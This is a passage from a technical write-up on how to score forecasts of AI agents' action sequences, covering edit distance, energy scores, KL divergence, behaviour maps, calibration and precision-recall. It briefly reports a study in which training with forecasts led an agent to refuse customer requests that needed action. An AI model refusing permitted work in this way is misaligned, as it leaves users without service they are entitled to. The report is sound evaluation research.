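
The two scores nearly agree for predictions of a single activity. For five activities, the prefix score falls to 0.15 while Damerau similarity is still 0.55. But the random predictor's Damerau similarity is 0.47 at that length, so a predictor can get most of the 0.55 just by knowing which activities can follow which. A forecast with little skill can therefore score above 0.5.

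Prefix match gives no credit for anything after the first difference, so one early error can outweigh an otherwise accurate forecast. If a forecast of the deletion run opened with "read, list" instead of "list, read" and got the rest right, its prefix match would be 0, even though it predicted the deletion, the failed backup and their order correctly. Its Damerau similarity would be 0.83. An agent that has to inspect ten files can open them in any order, and a forecaster has almost no chance of guessing which order it will use. In Yagubyan's experiments, repeated runs of the same agent often diverged within the first two tool calls, so even a second copy of the agent would often match only a very short prefix.

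Prefix match suits someone who plans to act on the forecast step by step and needs to know how long it stays right. When the agent has many acceptable routes, prefix match is a poor measure of whether the forecast describes the whole run.

Tax, Verenich and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks*, replaced the map of states with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They generated each suffix as a rollout, stopping when the network predicted the end of the case. They scored only the suffix, by Damerau similarity. On a log of applications for financial products, their network scored 0.35 and Polato and colleagues' method scored 0.05. On a log of environmental permits from a Dutch municipality, the scores were 0.15 and 0.03.

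The permit log has 381 types of event, and almost every case in it has a unique sequence of events, so a score of 0.15 there may reflect more skill than a much higher score on a simple process. Polato and colleagues' method averaged 0.82 on their help-desk log. Similarity scores from different forecasters are comparable only if they are computed on the same set of runs, with the same rule for when two actions match.

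### Which single run to submit

Edit distance compares one predicted sequence with one real sequence, so a behaviour model that assigns probabilities to many runs must first pick one. The two process-prediction methods do this differently. Tax and colleagues' network takes the most likely activity at each step. Polato and colleagues search for the path with the highest overall probability, by giving each move a weight of minus the logarithm of its probability and finding the path with the smallest total weight.

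Choosing the most likely action at each step can produce a different run from searching for the most likely whole run. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by editing the code in 60% of runs and by changing a setting in the other 40%. It has four equally likely ways to finish after editing the code, but only one after changing the setting. The step-by-step method leads to a code edit and one of its four endings, a run with a probability of 15%. A search over whole runs finds the one that changes the setting, which has a probability of 40%.

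The settings change is the better forecast for exact match. The code edit may do better on edit similarity if its four endings share most of their steps, because the forecast is then close to the real run 60% of the time. With either metric, the evaluator sees only one of the runs to which the model assigns some probability, and comparing forecasts with that run alone can favour a forecaster that always predicts the most common route.

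### Which actions can change places

Tax and colleagues chose Damerau distance, which allows swaps, because many business processes have parallel branches. A bank may check an applicant's income and identity in either order, so a forecast that reverses them is hardly wrong. Levenshtein distance counts the reversal as two edits, while Damerau distance counts it as one. They took the swap operation from a 1964 paper by F. J. Damerau on correcting spelling errors.

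A distance therefore assumes something about which actions can be reordered without changing the run. Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two different neighbouring actions as two edits, while Damerau distance counts it as one, whatever the actions do. If an agent reads two unrelated files, even one edit is too many, because the order makes no difference. Swapping "back up" and "delete" on the same file should still count as two, because the backup only works if it comes first.

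Evaluators can instead make the assumption explicit by treating two neighbouring actions as interchangeable if either order leaves the environment in the same state and gives the agent the same information. They can put such actions into a standard order, such as alphabetical, in both the predicted and the real run, then compute the ordinary Levenshtein distance. Reordering interchangeable actions then adds nothing to the distance, while the swap in forecast A still adds 2.

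This works best for narrow tools whose effects the evaluator knows. It is harder for shell commands, because a script's name may not show which files it changes. When the evaluator is unsure, they can run both orders in copies of the environment and compare the results.

An agent may send several tool calls at once, which the log then lists one after another in an order nobody chose. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (Ali, Dumas and Milani, 2025) addresses a related gap in process prediction, where most methods give each future activity a single timestamp. Its system uses separate models to predict the next activity, the time until it starts and how long it takes, so each predicted activity has a start and an end. The system predicts all open cases together because they compete for the same staff.

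Their purpose is to plan staffing, but start and end times would also help with scoring. If two activities overlapped, an evaluator has good reason not to penalize a prediction for listing them in a different order. Agent logs that record when each tool call started and finished would allow the same check.

### Weighted edits

Edits can have different weights. An evaluator might give an extra "read" or "list" a weight of 0.1, because these actions change nothing, and every other edit a weight of 1. Forecast B would then be 0.1 away from the real run. With unequal weights, the distance should no longer be divided by the longer run's length. The evaluator could instead divide it by the total weight of deleting the whole forecast and inserting the whole real run, which the distance can't exceed.

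Penalising a particular error heavily is harder than it looks, because the algorithm always picks the set of edits with the lowest total penalty. Suppose we raise the penalty for a swap to 5 so that forecast A scores worse. The distance becomes only 2, because two substitutions give the same result. If we also set a penalty of 5 for any insertion, deletion or substitution that involves "delete", the distance is still 2. The algorithm pairs the predicted "delete" with the real one, removes "back up" from before it and inserts "back up" after it.

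To penalize the reversal more, we would have to raise the penalty for moving "back up" as well, but that would also increase the penalty for a forecast that merely added a second, harmless backup. It is simpler to check separately whether the forecast has the two actions in the right order.

### Overlap without alignment

Some measures ignore position, such as Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items across both. Polato and colleagues used it to match an unfamiliar case to the known states of their model. They had one version for sets and another for bags, which are sets that keep count of repeats.

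Set overlap gives both A and B a perfect 1.00, since both contain the same six actions as the real run. If we count repeats, A still gets 1.00, while B has one extra "read" and gets six out of seven, or 0.86. Set overlap ignores order, so the forecast that misses the data loss gets a perfect score. It is still useful for questions where order doesn't matter, such as which files the agent will touch or which tools it will need.

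N-gram overlap compares stretches of $n$ consecutive actions, so it takes some of the order into account. The real run has five pairs of neighbouring actions. Forecast A has two of them, "list, read" and "verify, finish", and three pairs that never occur in the real run, so it shares two of the eight pairs found in either run, an overlap of 0.25. Forecast B has all five and adds only "read, read", so its overlap is five out of six, or 0.83.

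For these two forecasts, overlap of pairs scores the better one higher, and by the widest margin, but this depends on "delete" and "back up" being adjacent. If an agent lists the folder between all other actions, the runs "list, delete, list, back up, list" and "list, back up, list, delete, list" contain the same pairs. Their overlap is 1.00, although the data survive only in the second run. Comparing stretches of three actions would distinguish these runs, but would fail if the interruption were longer.

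### Runs of different lengths

Evaluators sometimes cut both runs to the length of the shorter one before comparing them. This hides errors in predicting when the agent will stop, and those errors can be large. In the log of financial applications, staff often recorded the same activity repeatedly in a row, sometimes eight or more times. Tax and colleagues found that their network predicted far too many repetitions and produced suffixes much longer than the real ones. Their score included that error because they divided the edit distance by the length of the longer suffix. When they removed the repeats from the log, similarity rose only from 0.35 to 0.39, so repetition wasn't the only problem.

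Agents can get stuck in the same way. Suppose an agent checks its work three times and finishes, but a forecast predicts 19 checks and then a finish. Turning the forecast's 20 steps into the real four takes 16 deletions, so the similarity is 0.20. If we cut the forecast to its first four steps, the only error is a "verify" in place of "finish", and the similarity rises to 0.75. Someone who used the full forecast to estimate the cost of the run would still be wrong by a factor of five.

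Truncating runs to equal length can also lower a good forecast's score. Cutting forecast B to six steps removes its "finish", so it needs two edits instead of one and its similarity falls from 0.86 to 0.67. Forecast A already has six steps, so it keeps its Damerau similarity of 0.83 and now ranks above B.

Truncating makes sense when a step limit or a budget ended one of the runs, because that run's length then doesn't indicate when the agent or the model would have stopped. If the forecast was cut short, it is fairer to compare it with every possible beginning of the real run and keep the smallest distance. The last row of the dynamic-programming table already contains these distances. For forecast B without its "finish", the closest beginning is the real run up to "verify", at a distance of 1.

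### Forecasting the next K actions

Some forecasts cover more than the next action but less than the whole run. In *Deep Learning for Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, Rama-Maneiro, Vidal and Lama (2020) distinguish recursive prediction, which is a rollout, from direct prediction of the entire suffix. Of the 21 deep-learning studies they list, 14 predicted the next activity and only five predicted the suffix. They also note that a model that uses other details of each event, such as who carried it out, must predict those details too, or it will lack inputs for later steps. This is harder for agents, because the missing inputs are whole web pages and terminal outputs.

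Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because their method skips the observations. At each step of a successful run, they ask the language model to list its next actions, starting with the one it is about to take. The target is the list of actions that the agent went on to execute. In their main notation, $K$ is the number of steps beyond the current one, so $K=2$ means three actions. The training loss is

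$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t,\dots,a_{t+K}\mid h_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the real list. Each term scores a short sequence, but unlike edit distance it has no rule for partial matches. A model that expects the right actions in the wrong order gets a good loss only if it also gives reasonable probability to the right order.

They report the agent's task scores and success rates, but don't score the finished forecasts as sequences, whether by exact match, prefix match or edit distance. They tried $K$ of 1, 2 and 4, and the agent did best with 2. They suggest that more distant actions depend too much on observations that aren't available when the forecast is made. This is plausible, but success rates alone don't show how fast the forecasts get worse with distance.

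One of their experiments does give indirect evidence about the forecasts. They trained a separate forecaster on the runs of an agent that had learned without forecasting, and used it to help choose among eight candidate actions at each step. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.0% at an early stage of training and from 69.0% to 72.0% at a later one. The forecasts evidently contained information about which actions lead to success, which is different from matching what the agent would have done by itself.

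In Yu and colleagues' customer-service experiments, training with forecasts lowered the agent's success rate on airline tasks from 26.2% to 16.2%. In 38% of those tasks the correct result is an unchanged database, so refusing the customer's request earns full reward. Early in training, the agent succeeded on 52% of these no-change tasks but only 8.9% of the tasks that required a change. Most of the successful runs were therefore refusals, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the forecaster carried refusals over to tasks that required action. Comparing its forecasts with all real runs, including the failed ones, would have tested that explanation directly.

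Scoring such short forecasts needs the same care as truncation, because a fixed window cuts off the end of a forecast that predicts the right actions too late. Suppose an agent has done "list, read" and its next three actions are "delete, back up, verify". Forecast A, "back up, delete, verify", gets one position right and has a Damerau similarity of 0.67. Forecast B, "read, delete, back up", gets no position right and has a similarity of 0.33, even though only B predicts the deletion before the backup. If we instead compare each forecast with the closest beginning of the agent's real continuation, both are one edit away.

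## How can a set of predicted runs be compared with a set of real runs?

An agent fixes a bug by route X in 60% of its runs and by a completely different route Y in the other 40%. The normalised edit distance is 0 between two runs on the same route and 1 between runs on different routes. One behaviour model samples the two routes in these proportions, and another always predicts X.

The sampler and the agent take different routes with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, so the expected distance between a rollout and a real run is 0.48. The model that always predicts X is wrong only when the agent takes Y, so its expected distance is 0.40. The sampler is a perfect model, yet it scores worse than one that gives no probability to 40% of the agent's runs. Testing on more runs doesn't fix this, because both figures are long-run averages. If a model predicts X with probability $q$, its expected distance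 is $0.6-0.2q$, which is lowest when $q$ is 1.

### The energy score

The energy score corrects this by giving a forecast credit for its own spread. Let $\hat\tau$ and $\hat\tau'$ be two independent rollouts from the forecast $Q$, $\tau$ the real run, and $d$ a distance between runs. The score is the mean distance to the real run minus half the mean distance between two rollouts:

$$\text{ES}(Q,\tau)=\mathbb{E}\,d(\hat\tau,\tau)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(\hat\tau,\hat\tau')$$

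Lower scores are better. Two rollouts from the perfect sampler are 0.48 apart on average, so its expected score is 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. Rollouts from the model that always predicts X are identical, so nothing is subtracted and its expected score stays at 0.40. A model that predicts X with probability $q$ has an expected score of $0.24+(q-0.6)^2$, which is lowest when $q$ equals the true proportion of 0.6.

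Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2004). It generalises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters use for quantities such as temperature. If $d$ is the difference in length between two runs, the energy score reduces to the CRPS and measures how well a model forecasts the number of steps. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against scores that are intuitively appealing but improper, and the plain mean distance is one of these.

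An evaluator needs only one real run for each task but several rollouts, because the second term is calculated from pairs of rollouts. With 20 rollouts, there are 20 distances to the real run and 190 distances between pairs of rollouts, all of which take little compute.

### Which distances make the score proper

The energy score is proper only for some distances. Let $P$ be the real distribution of runs, and let $c_i = Q(\tau_i)-P(\tau_i)$ be the error in the forecast probability of run $\tau_i$. If we write out the expected scores of $Q$ and of the true distribution $P$ and subtract, we get

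$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{ES}(Q)-\mathbb{E}\,\text{ES}(P)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}c_i c_j\,d(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

The errors $c_i$ always add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the true probabilities get the best expected score in every case only if the double sum on the right is never positive when the weights add up to zero. Mathematicians call a distance with this property negative definite. The journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's report, also called *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, expresses the energy score using negative definite functions.

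Edit distance fails the condition. *Rational Kernels* (Cortes, Haffner and Mohri, 2004) proves that it is not negative definite unless the alphabet, here the set of possible actions, is trivial.

Two actions, "test" and "edit", are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the agent's run is "test", "edit, edit" or "test, edit, test", each with probability one third. A wrong forecast gives probability one half each to "test, edit" and "edit, test", and therefore none to the real runs. Both predicted runs are at Levenshtein distance 1 from every real run, while the real runs are at distance 2 from one another. The wrong forecast gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 and the true distribution gets 1.33 − 0.67 = 0.67. Lower is better, so the wrong forecast scores better than the truth. It still does if each distance is divided by the length of the longer run, with 0.19 against 0.26.

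This example depends on a forecast that lies between all the real runs, and it isn't clear how often real forecasts do. Evaluators who want to keep edit distance can check whether the double sum can be positive for the runs they have sampled, using a routine eigenvalue calculation on the table of distances.

Other distances keep the energy score proper. With a distance of 0 for identical runs and 1 for all others, the energy score becomes a form of the Brier score and gives no credit for predicting runs that are similar but not identical to the real one. An evaluator can also describe each run by a list of counts, such as how often each pair of neighbouring actions occurs, and use the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists. The score is then proper, but it is the same for any two forecasts that imply the same distribution of counts. Cortes and colleagues also describe a general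 way to construct positive definite kernels, a type of similarity measure, for sequences. If $k$ is such a kernel, the distance $k(\tau,\tau)+k(\tau',\tau')-2k(\tau,\tau')$ also keeps the score proper.

A proper score guarantees only that a perfect forecast gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Behaviour models are always imperfect, so the choice of distance can change which model ranks higher.

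### Measuring the gap between two distributions

If an evaluator has many real runs of the same task, they can compare the two distributions directly.

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\tau}|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|$$

Total variation equals the forecast's largest error about the probability of any event, which makes it the easiest of these measures to interpret. It is hard to estimate because almost every long run is unique. Two samples from the same agent may share no runs, so counting runs would suggest a total variation near 1. An evaluator who can get both the agent's and the model's probability for each run can use those instead of counts. Total variation also ignores how similar two different runs are.

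**KL divergence** is the average, over real runs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

KL divergence is the forecast's average log loss on real runs minus the loss that a perfect forecast would get, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Run logs alone give only the log loss, because the perfect forecast's loss depends on the agent's own probabilities. This loss is unknown but the same for every behaviour model, so the difference in log loss between two models on the same run logs estimates the difference in their KL divergences. KL divergence also gives no credit for near misses, and it is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to something the agent does.

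**Jensen-Shannon distance** avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average $M$:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. Fujikawa and colleagues apply it to how often each type of action occurs in a run. This version can be computed from sampled runs alone, and a few are enough because there are far fewer types of action than possible runs. It ignores the order of the actions.

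**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of predicted and real runs, we pair each predicted run with a different real one so that the total distance is as small as possible, then average the distances between the pairs. We can compute it from samples and a distance between runs, without knowing any probabilities, but it misses any difference between runs that the chosen distance doesn't capture. In the two-route example, it is 0 for the perfect sampler and 0.40 for the model that always predicts X.

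Wasserstein distance needs several real runs per task. With only one real run, every predicted run is matched to it, so the Wasserstein distance equals the mean distance, and the model that always predicts X scores better, at 0.40 against 0.48. Pooling runs from different tasks gives larger samples, but a model that predicts the right runs for the wrong tasks would then get a perfect score.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used such measures to judge whether simulated agents open doors, hammer nails and handle objects as people do. They computed Wasserstein distances separately for states and actions. They also used dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences by stretching or compressing parts of them, and averaged the result over all pairs of an agent run and a human run. Like mean edit distance,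 that average has no term for the spread among the agent's own runs, so an agent that always moved in the most typical human way could score better than one that varied as people do.

### The deletion example as a distribution

Suppose again that the agent backs up the file first in 90% of runs and deletes it first, losing the data, in the other 10%. Three behaviour models forecast its runs. One predicts data loss in 1% of runs and another never predicts it. The third predicts data loss in 10% of runs but adds a second, harmless "read" to every run.

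| | Loss in 1% | No loss | Loss in 10%, extra "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.144 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, action frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance, normalised Levenshtein | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| Expected energy score, normalised Levenshtein (truth: 0.030) | 0.0327 | 0.0333 | 0.143 |

The model with the right rate of data loss comes last on every measure, though it ties for last on KL divergence. The extra "read" affects all of its runs, so none matches a real run exactly, while the other two models are wrong about only a tenth of the runs. The Jensen-Shannon distance is zero for the model that never predicts data loss, because both orders contain the same six actions.

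The evaluator can avoid this result by deciding, before scoring, which runs count as the same. If they remove repeated reads that change nothing, the third model gets a perfect score on all five measures and the other two keep their scores.

### Classifiers and kernels

Evaluators can also test whether predicted runs differ detectably from real ones by training a classifier to tell them apart and measuring its accuracy on runs it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\text{TV})/2$. This is only 54.5% for the model that predicts data loss in 1% of runs, whereas a classifier could spot the extra "read" every time.

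If a classifier distinguishes predicted runs from real ones with 80% held-out accuracy, the total variation between them is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that the two sets are alike, because a better classifier might find a difference. High accuracy can also come from a trivial difference, such as how a command is formatted.

Guo and colleagues ran a version of this test with people as the classifiers. Participants easily recognised conventional agents as non-human but struggled to tell the researchers' own agents from people.

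Kernel tests don't require training. They add the average similarity within the predicted runs to the average similarity within the real runs, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. To judge whether the resulting gap could be due to chance, evaluators shuffle the labels "predicted" and "real" many times and recompute it each time. If the similarity is the negative of a distance, the gap is twice the difference between the forecast's expected energy score and the expected score of the true distribution.

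### Run-level divergence as a sum of step divergences

KL divergence has an advantage over the other measures because we can split it into steps. If the forecast uses the real environment, only the action probabilities remain in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Now we average both sides over the agent's real runs. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions of runs. On the right, for each history $h_t$ that the agent reaches, the average over its next action is by definition the KL divergence between the agent's and the model's action probabilities at that point. This gives the chain rule:

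$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

For the model that predicts data loss in 1% of runs, only the third step adds to the divergence. The agent splits 90 to 10 at that step and the model predicts 99 to 1, so the step divergence is 0.144, which is also the divergence for the whole run.

The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, is an average over histories that the real agent visits, so recorded runs are enough to compare models by this measure. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, is an average over the model's own rollouts, so an evaluator would need to know what the agent would do in situations that only the model reaches.

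For the same reason, KL divergence depends very little on what a model does after it leaves the agent's usual paths. Suppose a model is perfect except that 10% of its rollouts end in a loop the agent never enters. Its KL divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats, whether the loop is harmless or wipes the disk.

If several agents act at the same time, the sum has an extra term called total correlation, which is zero if the agents' choices are independent given the history. Itkin shows this for small statistical models that predict each agent's next opinion and then draw the opinions independently. Suppose two agents always make the same choice, and each of two options comes up half the time. A model that gives each option a 50% chance but draws the agents' choices separately has the correct probabilities for each agent alone, but the extra term still adds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, in every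 round.

### From divergence to the probability of an event

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Even an average divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 0.5 nats over 50 steps, which makes the limit $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5. The forecast probability of any event, such as the agent deleting the file or finishing the task, could then be wrong by up to 50 percentage points. Above 2 nats in total, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts how wrong the forecast could be.

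Errors nearly this large are possible. If an agent loses the data in 82% of runs and the model predicts 34%, the divergence between the real and predicted runs can be as little as 0.49 nats. That divergence could all come from one step, but many small errors can also have a large effect. Suppose the agent is equally likely to read or edit at each of 50 steps, and the model gives editing a probability of 43%. The divergence is just under 0.01 nats per step, but the agent makes at least 24 edits in about 66% of real runs and only about 28% of predicted ones.

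To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point for every event, the whole run's divergence must be at most $2\times 0.01^2$, or 0.0002 nats. For a 50-step run, that is 0.000004 nats per step. Even this guarantee is weak for rare events. If an agent leaks a password in 0.5% of runs, a forecast of zero is within one percentage point.

The actual error is often much smaller than the limit. In the deletion example, a divergence of 0.144 nats allows an error of 27 percentage points, but the model that predicts data loss in 1% of runs is off by only 9 points. Itkin extends the inequality to any bounded quantity of a run by multiplying the limit by the quantity's range. He also warns that a model with a lower KL divergence, and therefore a smaller limit, can still forecast the event we care about less accurately than another model. Evaluators should therefore measure that event directly in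 rollouts.

### Agent Behavior Maps

Measuring run-level KL divergence between many agents takes a lot of compute, because every agent has to do its own runs and every other agent has to compute the probabilities of those runs. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa and colleagues try to estimate these divergences from one shared set of recorded runs, without running each new agent in the environment.

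For each recorded step, each agent's harness builds the language model's input from the shared history, and the model computes the log-likelihood of the recorded action. Subtracting the agent's average log-likelihood from each of these values gives its coordinates on the map. Two agents are close if, relative to their own averages, they assign similar log-likelihoods to the same actions in the same situations.

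The distance between two agents is approximately related to KL divergence. When two sets of action probabilities are close, their KL divergence is about half the average squared difference of their log probabilities. In the reading and editing example, this approximation gives 0.0100 nats per step, and the exact value is 0.0099. The approximation is poor when the probabilities are far apart. For an agent that splits 90 to 10 and a model that splits 99 to 1, it gives 0.27, while the exact value is 0.144.

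Fujikawa and colleagues compute two estimates. The step-based one squares the difference between the two agents at each step, then multiplies half the average by the average run length. The run-based one adds up the differences over a whole run before squaring. If one agent gives every action in a run a slightly lower probability than the other does, these differences build up, and the run-based estimate can become far too large. Fujikawa and colleagues also prove a limit on each estimate's error, which grows in proportion to the maximum run length for the step-based estimate and to the square of that length for the run-based one. Both limits are useful only if the two agents are similar and the recorded runs resemble what the agents themselves would do.

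To check the estimates, eight open-weight language models were run in the same harness on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. All eight completed runs on the same 988 tasks, for a total of 7,904 runs and 187,961 steps. Every model scored every run, which gave directly measured KL divergences for all 28 pairs of models, averaged over the two directions.

| | Step-based estimate | Run-based estimate |
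|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured KL | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Typical error (root mean square, nats) | 2,056 | 29,792 |
| Median factor of overestimation | 7.5 | 74 |

Both estimates put the pairs in nearly the right order, with the step-based one slightly better, but both are much too large. More data doesn't correct this. When Fujikawa and colleagues increased the number of recorded runs from 100 to 3,200, the random variation in the step-based estimates fell from about 7% to 1%, but the median overestimate stayed between 7.5 and 7.6. They attribute most of the overestimate to the approximation. A typical error of about 2,000 nats also suggests that some of the measured divergences were in the hundreds, too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit how much the probability of an event can differ.

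### Tests on 100 models

Fujikawa and colleagues then placed 100 open-weight models on a map built from 500 ALFWorld runs by two of the models. They used it to predict each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual success rates for model size alone and for two methods based on the map:

| Environment | Model size | Nearest models on the map | Regression on map coordinates |
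|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The map helped most on ALFWorld, where the recorded runs came from, but model size alone predicted better than the map on MiniWoB++. The average log-likelihood, which the map leaves out, was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.20 on ALFWorld. The useful information was which actions a model gave high probability to in which situations.

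They also checked whether models that are neighbours on the map behave alike when run. For each model, they compared the average edit distance to its five nearest neighbours with the average distance to all the other models. On ALFWorld, the neighbours were closer by 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the five models with the most similar success rates and 0.40 for the five nearest in size. In one task they show, four of a Gemma model's five neighbours took the same short route as it did, while three of the five models nearest in size took longer ones.

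Some of this similarity could reflect similar ability, because strong models tend to find the same short solutions. After adjusting for success rate and size, the advantage on ALFWorld was still 0.61, but in the other three environments it was only 0.09 to 0.18. The advantage also shrank with distance on the map, and beyond about the 30th neighbour a model was no more similar than average. Each model ran each task only once, so the data don't show how these differences compare with the variation between repeated runs of one model.

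### What the map implies for behaviour models

Agent Behavior Maps compares agents with one another, and none of its experiments scores a forecast of an agent's runs. The same calculations would work with a behaviour model in place of one of the two agents, provided the model can compute the probability of a given action.

If the target agent's runs are available, the behaviour models' log losses on those runs show which model has the lower KL divergence, so the map isn't needed to choose between them. Comparing log losses also avoids the approximation that made the map's estimates too large. It works even if the target agent's interface hides its probabilities, whereas the map can't include such an agent.

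The way the map centres its coordinates also makes them unsuitable for scoring forecasts, because a forecast's probabilities need to be right in absolute terms as well as relative to each other. A behaviour model that gives every recorded action half the probability that another model gives it would have the same coordinates, although its log loss is 0.69 nats higher at every step. In the harness experiments, asking the model to reason before acting lowered the average log-likelihood of a recorded action by 6.2 nats, and centring removes this change too. That may be an advantage for comparing agents, since centring raised the correlation with measured KL.

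The map could be more useful before the target agent has done any runs. A tester could compute the target's coordinates, find its nearest neighbour among agents with existing runs, and use the neighbour's runs as the forecast. The ALFWorld results make this plausible for similar tasks, but the method needs a direct test against the target agent's later runs. It would also miss differences between agents in situations that the recorded runs don't contain. For example, if no recorded run includes a file without a backup, two agents can have identical coordinates even though only one would delete such a file.

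## How is agreement on outcomes scored?

Many people who forecast an agent's runs only need to know how the runs end. In the deletion example, they want to know whether the data survive, so forecast B's extra "read" no longer matters. A forecast can agree on outcomes by matching the ending of each run, matching how often each ending occurs over many runs, or ranking situations correctly by risk. None of these shows whether the forecast also predicted the right steps.

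### Endings, rates and rankings

To score endings run by run, an evaluator asks the forecaster to name one ending for each run and counts how often the forecaster is right. This works for an agent that nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. But if the agent loses the data at random in 10% of runs, a forecaster that always predicts that the data will survive is right 90% of the time, while a perfect model of the agent, sampled once per run, is right only 82% of the time. The perfect model also scored worse on mean edit distance.

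Comparing rates removes this problem. Over many runs, the perfect model predicts data loss in 10% of them and the other forecaster predicts it in none. But errors on different tasks can cancel out. Suppose the agent works equally often in large and small folders and loses data in 18% of runs in large folders and 2% in small ones. A forecaster that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall rate of 10% right.

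The forecaster only has to give large folders a higher risk than small ones to rank them correctly. Forecasts of 3% for large folders and 1% for small ones do this, even though they predict only a fifth of the actual losses. A correct ranking is enough for a tester choosing where to look for failures, but not for someone deciding whether the agent is safe enough to release.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Evaluators usually check this by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of runs in that bin where the predicted event happened. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin.

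Calibration therefore tests rates, but more strictly than a comparison of overall rates does. The forecaster with the swapped percentages fails, because the runs it gave an 18% risk lose the data only 2% of the time. But a forecaster that gives every run a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish risky folders from safe ones.

### The Brier score and the log score

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of data loss, and let $y$ be 1 if the run loses the data and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, and the log score is the log loss from earlier sections applied to the ending of a run instead of its actions:

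$$\text{Brier}=(p-y)^2\qquad \text{log score}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Evaluators compute both scores for each run and average each over all runs. Lower is better. Both are strictly proper, so they serve the first level better than counting correct endings. A forecaster that sees a 10% risk can't improve its expected score by reporting a flat "no". Both scores are also sensitive to errors in predicted rates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) says that proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness together. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so a calibrated forecaster that separates risky runs from safe ones scores better than one that gives every run the average risk.

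### Area under the precision-recall curve

To score a ranking, an evaluator picks a threshold and flags every run whose predicted risk is at or above it. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail, and recall is the share of failing runs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve, called AUPRC, is the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

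In the folder example, flagging only the large folders catches 90% of the losses at a precision of 18%. Flagging every folder catches the remaining 10% of losses, but precision falls to 10%. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.172. A random ranking would get 0.10, the rate of data loss.

The table compares the forecasts so far, with the risk for large folders first:

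| Forecast | Overall rate (real: 10%) | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% and 2% (correct) | 10% | 0.084 | 0.285 | 0.172 |
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| 3% and 1% | 2% | 0.095 | 0.379 | 0.172 |
| 2% and 18% | 10% | 0.109 | 0.475 | 0.092 |

AUPRC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster that gives 3% and 1% gets the same area as one that gives the correct probabilities. Its Brier and log scores are worse than those of the forecaster that gives every run 10%, but a tester with time to check only half the folders would find far more failures using the 3% and 1% forecasts.

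### Why two proper scores can disagree

Suppose we no longer know the folder size, and the agent deletes first in 10% of runs. One forecaster gives deleting first a probability of 1%, and another gives it 30%.

| | Share of runs | Brier, 1% forecast | Brier, 30% forecast | Log score, 1% forecast | Log score, 30% forecast |
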